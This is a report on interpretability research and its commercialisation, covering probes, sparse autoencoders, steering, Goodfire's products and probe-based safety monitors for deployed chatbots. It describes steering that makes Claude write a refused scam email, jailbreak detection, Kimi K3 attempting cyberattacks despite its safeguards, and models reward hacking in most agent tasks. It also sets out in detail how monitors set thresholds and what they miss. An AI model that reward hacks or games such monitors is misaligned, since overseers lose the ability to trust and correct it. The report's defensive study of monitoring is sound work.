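# The commercialisation of interpretability research and its effects on methods and norms

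## Interpretability research before companies sold it

Interpretability is the field of AI research that explains how a trained model produces its outputs. The field exists because engineers don't write a neural network's behaviour by hand. They choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well. Someone with the weights can reproduce every calculation the network makes and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies these internal computations, rather than only the inputs and outputs.

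For most of the field's history, universities, nonprofit groups and the research departments of AI companies did interpretability research without selling it. Since 2024, investors have funded companies that sell interpretability tools and services, and AI developers have signed contracts with those companies. This could change which methods researchers use, what they accept as evidence, what they publish and who chooses the problems, but only a comparison with earlier practice can show whether it has.

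### What researchers look at inside a model

A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons. For each word or piece of a word the model read, that layer produced 512 activations, one per neuron.

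Researchers at first hoped that each neuron would mean something on its own, and some do. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curved edges at a particular angle, and gives seven arguments for this reading. For instance, artificial drawings of curves activated the neurons, and rotating a picture shifted the activity to the neurons for the next angle. The team also set the weights by hand and got a detector that behaved much like the original.

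A feature is a recognisable concept that activations track. It need not correspond to a single neuron, and researchers usually treat features as directions, meaning fixed mixtures of neurons. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present at strengths x₁ and x₂, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, with another term for each additional feature.

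Many neurons responded to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Another, in Anthropic's small language model, was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity defeats the obvious research plan of studying a network one neuron at a time. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which a researcher can't consider separately.

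The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present in most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and lost the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, in opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

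Rarity matters because the features' directions overlap. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. So when one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of zero. A threshold can filter out an error of that size. It fails when several features are active together and the errors add up, but this seldom happens if the features are rare. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a large space can hold far more features than it has dimensions.

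Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how much of this applied to real networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) provided an example from working language models. Models have too few neurons to dedicate one to every two-word phrase. Instead, several neurons each responded to "social security" and to a mix of other text that differed from neuron to neuron. Only the phrase activated all of them at once, so their combined activity identified it.

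### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. To detect lions in photographs of the savannah, for example, a researcher runs many photographs through an image network, records the activations h at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for lions and low for empty grass. If this works on new photographs, the layer holds the information in an easily readable form. Alain and Bengio fitted probes for object categories throughout the image classifier ResNet-50. The error fell almost steadily from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last block of layers.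 The same method works on language models, where the property can be as simple as the number of lines in a piece of code, an example from *LPASS* (2025).

A probe that works shows that the information is in the model, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the method's unsolved problems. Probes also find only what researchers thought to look for.

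A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without such a list, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of features: h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one input. Training penalises both errors in the rewritten activations and the use of too many features at once. Two papers applied the idea to language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues.

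The Anthropic team split the 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. According to Anthropic's summary, a human evaluator scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, and the features scored much higher. The team also had one language model write a description of each feature and another predict from that description when the feature would be active. Features scored higher on this test too. Both tests measure how easily a reader can understand a feature, not how useful it is. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published the following May, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in public use, and extracted millions of features. Anthropic estimated that finding all of the model's features with the same technique would have taken far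 more computation than training the model did.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it runs. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. With that feature turned up, when a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* stresses that the model was given no hidden instruction to talk about bridges and no extra training. Unlike a probe, steering can show that a direction plays some causal part in a model's behaviour, because changing the direction's strength changes what the model does. When Anthropic's researchers turned up a feature for scam emails, for example, the model wrote one, which it would normally refuse to do.

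A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The car detector in InceptionV1 combines earlier detectors to respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example from a language model. When the model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Circuits appealed strongly to Olah and colleagues because claims about them can be shown to be wrong. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how editing its weights will change what it does. However, a statement about a dozen connected features covers very little of what a model does.

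### How researchers published, and what counted as evidence

Two groups did interpretability research, and for years they hardly read each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe this history from the perspective of the older group, the language-processing researchers. That group had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and from 2020 a dedicated track at ACL, one of the main conferences on language processing. The mechanistic group came largely from outside the discipline, and many joined because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Well before the field had customers, some people in their wider circle argued against publishing at all, because they thought the findings could speed up dangerous AI capabilities.

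Both groups faced criticism over their standards of evidence. Critics complained, with good reason, that the early probing papers lacked proper baselines, meaning simpler methods or controls to compare against. In badly designed experiments, many probes appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the newer mechanistic work inherited much of this criticism, because the patterns an SAE finds also need a separate causal check.

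Olah and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that interpretability had no shared way to judge its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making small claims that an experiment could disprove. They also worried that the usual tests measured whether a method was useful, when they should measure whether its claims were true. Later critics made nearly the opposite complaint. The proposal did not settle the matter, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes mechanistic interpretability as largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement.

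Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that academics could get a paper accepted for a new method whether or not anyone had shown a use for it. Researchers who did demonstrate a use risked being told that their work was "merely engineering". Many studies used small models and simple tasks, often predicting a single next word, although people use language models to write whole passages. Few studies compared interpretability methods with methods from outside the field. When the AxBench benchmark compared them for steering in 2025, prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed the interpretability methods.

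Orgad and colleagues advocate a new standard, actionability, so they have reason to describe the old habits harshly. But they are prominent members of the field describing their own reviewers, and a count of published work supports at least their point about small models.

### Open models and shared machines

For *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest model with published weights that each one studied. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns 25 per cent. Much stronger models with published weights existed by then. The researchers attribute the gap partly to engineering, since running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread across several machines.

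Their remedy combines NNsight, a free programming library in which a researcher describes an experiment in a few lines of code, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service that keeps large models loaded and runs the experiments on them. In their demonstration, the user picks three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, sets them all to 10, and gives the model the words "The truth is the". The continuation changes from something like "truth" to something like "lie". NNsight stores the experiment as an intervention graph, a file that specifies which activations to read, which to overwrite and where. It sends this file to NDIF, which applies the changes as the model runs and returns only the results the user requested. Because the graphs don't alter the model itself, many researchers can share one loaded copy. Sharing saves loading time,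 and in their tests the remote service was faster than a local machine once a model had about 3 billion parameters.

The US National Science Foundation paid for the project, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported several of its authors. The server code is also public. Other common tools, such as TransformerLens and pyvene, were free to download too. Anthropic kept its comparable internal system, Garçon, private.

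NDIF could not give researchers access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude. Its builders said it was technically feasible for companies to host closed models in the same way and encouraged them to do so. An academic could train an SAE on Llama, but could not repeat the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment on the same model without Anthropic's cooperation. Companies with closed models therefore controlled who could study some of the most interesting models before anyone was selling interpretability.

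### Whether anyone used the results

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tested the common complaint that interpretability research had little effect on how people build language systems. They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from 2018 to 2023 at two leading language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and all the papers that these cited or that cited them. A classifier sorted the papers outside the original set by subfield. In spring 2024 they also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability.

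The field did well on citation counts. A random interpretability and analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1 per cent chance of having more citations than a random machine-translation paper from the same year, and most of the citations came from outside the subfield. In the survey, 133 of the 138 respondents called the work important, and 60 per cent of those outside the field said it gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress since 2019 would have been slower, but still possible, without it. Interpretability researchers gave it less credit for that progress than outsiders did.

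Other authors cited the influential interpretability papers mostly as background, less often for a method, and least often to compare results. Highly cited papers from other subfields were cited mostly for their methods. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability work. Survey respondents rated interpretability work least important for engineering large language models, and 31 per cent said it did not matter there.

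Mosbach and colleagues drew a very positive conclusion about the impact of interpretability research. They looked at 456 papers from outside the field that relied heavily on one of its ten most cited works, and more than a third of these proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias. Two years later Orgad and colleagues, with Mosbach among them, cited the same study as evidence that the impact had been mainly conceptual, because most citations were not linked to any change in training, architecture or evaluation. The later reading fits most of the citations better, but the methods papers show that some researchers outside the field did build on interpretability work.

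For this report, the study's limited coverage matters more than the dispute over its conclusion. It covers two language-processing conferences but leaves out general machine-learning conferences and the blogs and forums where much mechanistic work appeared. Its collection ends in 2023, too early to include much work on SAEs. Only one survey respondent was an industry practitioner who was not a researcher, so the survey provides almost no evidence of what a business might have paid for.

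### Motives, and three things that are easy to confuse

Interpretability researchers never agreed on what the work was for. Some of Mosbach's respondents objected to measuring its usefulness at all. "It's cool! That's enough for me," one wrote. One of Alain and Bengio's aims was to find out what was wrong with networks that trained badly. People in the AI safety community hoped to detect when a model was deceiving its users, which is hard to do by questioning the model. Amodei shares that hope and adds two practical motives. Models of DNA and proteins may have learned patterns that biologists do not know about, and the law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that market.

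Money already influenced which of these aims researchers pursued. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities in the effective altruism movement, which focuses on catastrophic risk, had given millions in grants for mechanistic research. They also report that researchers from the older community adopted the label "mechanistic" partly because students and funders were looking for it. Anthropic's promising SAE results in 2023 also set off a rush of follow-up papers by outside researchers. So even before customers could influence the research agenda, academic curiosity was not the only influence on it.

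Much of the argument over commercialisation also conflates applied, corporate and sold research. Applied research uses interpretability to achieve something outside interpretability, as when a doctoral student uses a probe to find a training fault. Corporate research is whatever a company's staff investigate, however remote from any product. *Zoom In* came from OpenAI and *Toy Models of Superposition* mostly from Anthropic, and it would be hard to find purer research than the latter's study of how a model represents five features in two dimensions. Research is sold when a customer pays for the findings or for a tool based on them.

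Interpretability work can be any combination of applied, corporate and commercial. Amodei describes an exercise in which an Anthropic team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it, some of them using interpretability tools. This was applied corporate work, but it involved no customer. Golden Gate Claude looked more like a product, since anyone could talk to it on Anthropic's website, but the company offered it as a free research demonstration and took it down after 24 hours. Amodei has since announced that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries where explanations are particularly important, and that it is investing in interpretability start-ups.

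Some researchers worked on interpretability both before and after companies began selling it. In 2020 Olah and colleagues credited Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, with pointing out how much interpretability resembled a science that had not yet settled what to study or how to study it. In 2025 McGrath contributed to Sharkey and colleagues' list of the field's unsolved problems, with his affiliation given as Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability.

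## Goodfire and the market for interpretability tools

McGrath is one of Goodfire's three founders. He helped start DeepMind's interpretability team and left Google in March 2024, intending to make interpretability "useful" by building a company around it. The other two founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, had worked together at RippleMatch, a recruiting start-up. According to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for a venture capital firm, they left RippleMatch in 2023 because they had come to see the risks of AI as the most important problem to work on. That December, Ho argued on LessWrong that for-profit companies could grow far faster than nonprofits and would bring new money into AI safety.

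The three founded Goodfire in June 2024. In August they announced a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, compared the planned product to "brain surgery". Developers would see what was happening inside their models and adjust it directly, with less retraining and less trial and error with prompts.

Goodfire, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. In Delaware, where most venture-funded American companies incorporate, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the stated purpose. At least every two years, they must also report to shareholders on how the company has served that purpose. This gives directors some legal protection if they turn down a profitable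 deal for the sake of the mission, but it doesn't oblige them to turn one down. The law doesn't limit profits, require the company to publish its research, or prevent its owners from selling it. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they generally need 2 per cent of the shares between them, so a researcher without such a stake could not sue if they thought Goodfire had put sales ahead of science.

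### Ember, a tool for two public models

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as an online service that gave customers access to two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and to features that Goodfire had extracted from them with SAEs. Customers could search for a feature, see how active it was in a piece of text, and turn it up or down. They could also type a short description of the behaviour they wanted, and a function called Auto Steer chose the features and their strengths. Another function ranked the features that differed between paired examples of good and bad answers.

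Goodfire demonstrated several uses at the launch. One was a classifier for financial sentiment built from three features: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". It was right 75 per cent of the time. Goodfire suggested that such classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning, but gave no accuracy figure for either alternative, so a customer could not tell whether 75 per cent was good. Another demonstration was aimed at jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. When a jailbreak feature became active, the software turned up the model's refusal feature.

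Goodfire was open about how steering could fail. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes a test in which the team asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a feature for pirate speech. At 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared, and at about 0.5 the whole style changed. At 0.6, most of the facts were still correct, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model used nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, yet the language model grading the answers still gave a high score because Goodfire had asked it to judge only coherence and pirate style. The team did not know how steering damaged the model's factual recall.

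Ember was cheap. In August 2025, Contrary Research listed prices of $0.35 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger one, with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer who used the larger model continuously at that limit would have paid about $4,100 a month. Contrary Research also reported that token use was nearly tripling every month, but gave no starting figure. Much of the use came from researchers. More than 200 people in 15 countries tried Goodfire's tools at a hackathon in November 2024, before the full launch. Early partners included the Japanese internet company Rakuten and two organisations that test AI models, Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

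Investors were more enthusiastic than those prices would justify. In April 2025, Goodfire raised $50 million at a valuation of $200 million. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and includes Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic took part. He considered mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. This was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, and it drew a lot of attention for a small investment. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's contribution at $1 million, or 2 per cent of the round.

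The following month Goodfire released Paint With Ember, which applied the same idea to pictures. The image model behind it, SDXL-Turbo, divides its internal representation of a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. Goodfire found 10,240 features in these patches, and users could paint with them by choosing a concept and marking where it should appear.

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its Llama post saying that it no longer supported the demo or the API. The notice gives no reason, but Balsam has since explained a weakness in the method. In *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled that Ember users had to find a "sweet spot", because too little steering did nothing and too much produced gibberish. He explained that models represent some concepts along curves, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. Steering from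 Monday to Friday in a straight line cuts through the middle of the circle, where there is no day, so the model receives activations unlike any it normally produces. Steering along the curve works much better.

The SAEs that Ember depended on remained available after it closed, because Goodfire had published them in January 2025. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has since added Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE, "by popular demand". Researchers lost a convenient tool, but they would have been worse off if Goodfire had kept the SAEs secret.

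### Silico, and work on customers' own models

In the same month as the notice about Ember, Goodfire raised $150 million in its next funding round at a valuation of $1.25 billion, about six times its valuation ten months earlier. B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a plan to work "deeply and selectively" with organisations that build their own models, whereas Ember had offered two public models to anyone with a credit card. Goodfire would do this work using a platform it called a model design environment, which was for shaping and monitoring models (Goodfire calls this intentional design) and for extracting scientific knowledge from them.

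Silico, which began as an internal tool, turned this platform into a product. It is an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a model, using Goodfire's computing systems or the customer's own. The product's web page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, describes several services. A customer can break a prediction down into features to check whether a biology model is relying on biology or on a quirk of its dataset. Someone training a model can run a "health check" for problems such as undertraining, then change the data or the training objective. Goodfire advertises Silico for all types of AI model, and Balsam said that it could handle models with more than a trillion parameters. Silico's agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

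Early users have used Silico to investigate some scientific questions. Cameron Berg, a researcher who tested an early version, inserted concepts into models' activations. The models could not tell whether anything had been inserted, but they answered accurately when Berg asked which concept it was. Another user repaired a model that had begun starting its answers with the same token after a failed round of reinforcement learning, restoring variety by editing the weights instead of retraining. Other projects have less to do with explaining models. Baseten is using Silico to compress the memory that a language model needs while generating text, and Prime Intellect is using it to automate the later stages of training. Balsam called the product "a pretty general purpose tool" for machine-learning research, with interpretability as a speciality. If Goodfire moves further towards general-purpose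 tools, its sales figures will become a less reliable measure of demand for interpretability.

A subscription costs $1,000 a month and covers roughly five to ten automated experiments a week. Goodfire also gives grants to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences. Balsam said the company was "not currently making significant money at this price". When his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, contrasted the subscription with Goodfire's earlier "7 figure deals with huge companies", Balsam replied that the company would keep doing that work too. If Labenz's figure is right, one such deal brings in at least as much as 80 annual subscriptions, so a few large customers could bring in far more revenue than all the individual subscribers.

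### Customers and revenue

Goodfire has not published its revenue, profits or losses, or number of paying customers, and it uses "partner" and "customer" loosely. It called the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft partners in its February 2026 funding announcement, but called the first two customers, along with Rakuten, in an advertisement for a research engineer. Goodfire calls Prima Mente, a company that builds medical AI models, a partner, while SiliconANGLE (2026) calls it one of Goodfire's first customers. A research partner may contribute a model and some data instead of a fee, so these names are weak evidence of what anyone pays.

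Estimates of the market's size are also weak. Contrary Research puts sales of "explainable AI" at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030, but that category includes software for auditing fairness and tracing decisions, most of which has nothing to do with reading activations. The firm's profile of Goodfire is more useful on the risks. The most likely buyers are the large AI developers, and they can afford to do the work themselves. Anthropic, for example, invests in Goodfire and has one of the best-known interpretability teams.

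### Who works at Goodfire

Goodfire has recruited from the same places that produced much of the earlier research. It says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from OpenAI, Google and Palantir. Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* at OpenAI, praised the company in its first funding announcement and later joined it. Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In* and a co-founder of Anthropic, is an adviser. Other employees left nonprofits they had founded, or put academic careers on hold.

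In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (July 2025), Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time. If he was roughly right, one well-funded employer could noticeably change what the field worked on just by hiring. High pay makes that easier, and in July 2026 Goodfire's *Research Lead, Training* offered $400,000 to $600,000 a year, plus shares.

Many of the other jobs are typical of a growing software company. The job site TrueUp counted 25 openings at Goodfire, including six in marketing and growth, four in sales and four in software engineering. These were the vacancies at one point in time, and they don't show who already works there. A company with plenty of scientists may just need its first salespeople.

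The customer-facing technical jobs are more informative about how the research works. Goodfire's *Field Team* advertisement offers a salary of $200,000 to $325,000 for an engineer who will work inside customers' codebases and run short pilots that "prove value fast". The engineer must adapt new methods from Goodfire's researchers to work reliably for customers. The engineer also looks for problems that several customers share and reports them to the research teams, so these problems can directly influence Goodfire's research agenda.

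### Other companies and free alternatives

Contrary Research describes several smaller commercial rivals to Goodfire. Tilde raised $8 million from Khosla Ventures. A week before Ember appeared, it released Sieve, a set of tools for controlling models with SAEs, and it has since concentrated on making interpretability models cheaper to train. Wisent raised between £250,000 and £500,000 from Entrepreneur First and Transpose. It sells guardrails that compare activations from small sets of good and bad examples. These guardrails take minutes to set up and don't need an SAE. Reticular works only on protein models and has used SAE features to control properties such as how much of a protein's surface is exposed to water.

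Transluce is a nonprofit that publishes datasets for other groups to use, including WeirdChat, a collection of questions to which language models reliably give strange answers. It also works with AI companies. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training. Goodfire, a venture-funded company, is also working for OpenAI under that agreement.

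The free services limit what a company can charge for the basics. Researchers can browse the features of open-weight models on Neuronpedia, and NDIF runs experiments on large open models at public expense. EleutherAI, an open research group, also gives its tools away. The free and paid parts of the field use each other's work. Neuronpedia hosts Goodfire's SAE, and Goodfire has used Transluce's WeirdChat to demonstrate its own methods. Goodfire now charges most for having experienced researchers work on a customer's private model, which customers can't get for free.

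### Whether customers help the science

Goodfire's case for selling interpretability rests partly on scale. The difficulty of the engineering needed to study large models helped keep academics on small ones, but a company with more than $200 million in funding can pay for that work. Balsam said Goodfire had repeated an earlier study, about predicting what a dataset will teach a model, using Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. He argued that interpretability's reputation as a science of toy models was out of date. Through Silico, Goodfire also rents this capacity to outsiders, some of whom could never have built it themselves.

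Selling interpretability tools can also test the methods behind them. A researcher who chooses both the method and the task can choose a task on which the method works, but customers bring their own models and faults, and they notice if a fault is still there. Goodfire wrote in February 2026 that work on real models and applications provides "empirical feedback" for its research. Having several clients should make the test harder, since a method that relies on a peculiarity of one company's model will probably fail on the next. When talks about a sale to OpenAI failed, Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several developers.

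Commercial pressure does seem to have improved one habit, comparing interpretability methods with methods from outside the field. Buyers have an obvious reason to ask for such comparisons. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises an intervention that costs about 90 times less than using a second language model as a judge. Academic papers often left out comparisons of this kind, and Goodfire did not include one for the financial classifier in 2024.

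However, the rest of the field benefits from customers' tests only if it hears about the failures. Balsam said Goodfire had published nearly all of its research, and the pirate experiment shows that the company has been willing to publish awkward results about a product on the day it goes on sale. Goodfire has less reason to publish a failed pilot inside a customer's codebase. The customer may not want its problems made public, and Goodfire has little to gain from describing a method that a client paid for and abandoned.

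Customers may also be paying for control over a model rather than an understanding of it. A company whose chatbot misbehaves wants it fixed, and may not care why it went wrong. The pirate experiment shows that control is possible without understanding, since Goodfire could change the model's style at will without knowing why its factual accuracy fell. Better tools narrow this gap but don't close it. In one WeirdChat question, someone at a party has had four drinks while everyone else has had eight, and asks whether to drive home. Models consistently say yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a single neuron whose activity rose with the number of drinks, but not by enough. Increasing the neuron's activity corrected the answer without side effects.

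Many customers would be happy to stop there, but in the same interview Balsam called steering "cheating" as a solution. Steering proves that the neuron matters, but it does not explain how to train a model in which the neuron responds correctly. Working that out takes slower research, and the customer with the chatbot already has what it wanted.

The doubt is weaker when the customer is a scientist. The Arc Institute, which built the genome model Evo 2, wants to know what the model has learned about biology. A model that merely behaves well is of little use for that, so Goodfire has to provide a true explanation.

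## Probes sold as monitors for deployed models

A company that runs a public chatbot needs less from interpretability than the Arc Institute does. It has far more conversations than its staff could read and wants to know which ones to look at, such as those in which a user asks for help breaking into a network. A probe can pick these out with little computation and without explaining anything. Google runs probes on its main language model, Gemini; Rakuten runs them on messages to its AI agents; and Goodfire offers them as a monitor for models that other companies host.

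### From labelled examples to a running monitor

The method adds a few steps to the one Alain and Bengio used on photographs. The builder first collects examples and labels them harmful or harmless. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts to study questions about biological weapons. Half the prompts were harmful, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote all of them. The builder then runs the examples through the model to be monitored and records the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Each token produces its own list of activations, so a simple probe averages these lists into one. The builder then trains the probe to give harmful prompts high scores and harmless ones low scores.

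Someone then has to choose the threshold score at which the system reacts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of several error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions 2. These weights reflect how bad Google considers bothering an ordinary user compared with missing an attacker, and another company could reasonably choose others.

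After that, the probe can run alongside the model. When its score passes the threshold, the system can block the answer or send the session to a slower check.

Probes cost less to run than a second language model because they reuse activations that the served model has already computed. A second model has to read the whole conversation from scratch. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which adds about 25 per cent to the cost of running the service. A probe adds only a little arithmetic for each token, which they put at about 0.1 per cent. That figure is only illustrative. The true cost depends on details of Claude's architecture that Anthropic keeps secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check the most important number in the argument for probes.

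If sessions flagged by the probe go to a second check, the total cost is c₁ + f·c₂, where c₁ is the cost of the probe, c₂ is the cost of the second check, and f is the share of harmless sessions that the probe flags. Harmful sessions are too rare to affect the total much. If the probe costs 0.1 per cent as much as the served model, the second check costs as much as the served model, and f is 5.5 per cent, then monitoring adds about 5.6 per cent to the bill, nearly all of it for the second check.

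### Goodfire's monitor on Baseten

In October 2026, Goodfire introduced a monitor of this kind on Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, and tested it on Kimi K3. Anyone hosting that model has a reason to want a monitor, because its own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in an evaluation by British and American government testers, published by NIST, the US standards agency. Sessions can also be very long. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can take in a million tokens at once, the length of several novels.

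Press reports give two sets of results for the monitor. In one, it detected 94 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7 per cent of good ones, and checking 1,500 sessions cost $51, compared with $233 for a language model doing the same job. In the other, it detected 93 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 5.5 per cent of good ones. The difference could come from raising the threshold on a single probe, which would lower both rates, or from using two versions of the monitor. Most buyers would probably prefer the second set of results, in which the monitor misses one more of every hundred bad sessions but wrongly flags about three fewer of every hundred good ones.

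At $51, the monitor costs 3.4 cents a session and saves nearly 80 per cent, which matters to a host with millions of sessions. Kramár and colleagues estimate a far larger saving from a probe alone, which they say cuts the cost by a factor of more than 10,000. A probe that reuses existing activations should cost almost nothing, so most of the $51 probably pays for something else, perhaps a language model that rereads the flagged sessions.

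### How many flags are right

A buyer can't work out what share of flags will be correct from the detection rate and false-alarm rate alone, because it also depends on how common bad sessions are. If a share p of sessions are bad, and the monitor has detection rate s and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). Here is the result for 100,000 sessions.

| Bad sessions | Caught (at 93%) | False alarms (at 5.5%) | Flags that are right | Flags that are right at 94% and 8.7% |
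|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 46,500 | 2,750 | 94% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 9,300 | 4,950 | 65% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 930 | 5,445 | 15% | 10% |
| 100 | 93 | 5,495 | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Public traffic probably belongs near the bottom of the table, since most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking anything. With 100 bad sessions in 100,000, a reviewer would have to open about 60 flagged sessions to find one bad one. A host that automatically blocked flagged users would mostly block innocent people. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. The monitor is still useful if someone or something reviews the flagged sessions, because it reduces the number to check from 100,000 to about 5,600 and misses only seven of the bad ones.

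The top row is plausible for a different kind of customer. AI developers want to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task by cheating at it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts at common agent tasks by three leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3. If a probe had the same error rates as the Baseten monitor, nearly all its flags on those attempts would be correct. A developer checking a training run could therefore get a much smaller share of false alarms than a host screening the public, even if they bought equally accurate monitors.

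The obvious second stage for the host is a language model that rereads flagged sessions, but how much it helps depends on which legitimate sessions the probe flags by mistake. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests, it caught 91 per cent of short attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary prompts and 14 per cent of legitimate security questions. If it reread the 5,588 flagged sessions in the bottom row, the lower false-alarm rate would leave about 85 correct flags and 16 wrong ones, which a small team could handle. The higher rate would leave the same 85 correct flags and about 770 wrong ones. The higher rate is more likely if the sessions a probe wrongly flags mostly look like attacks.

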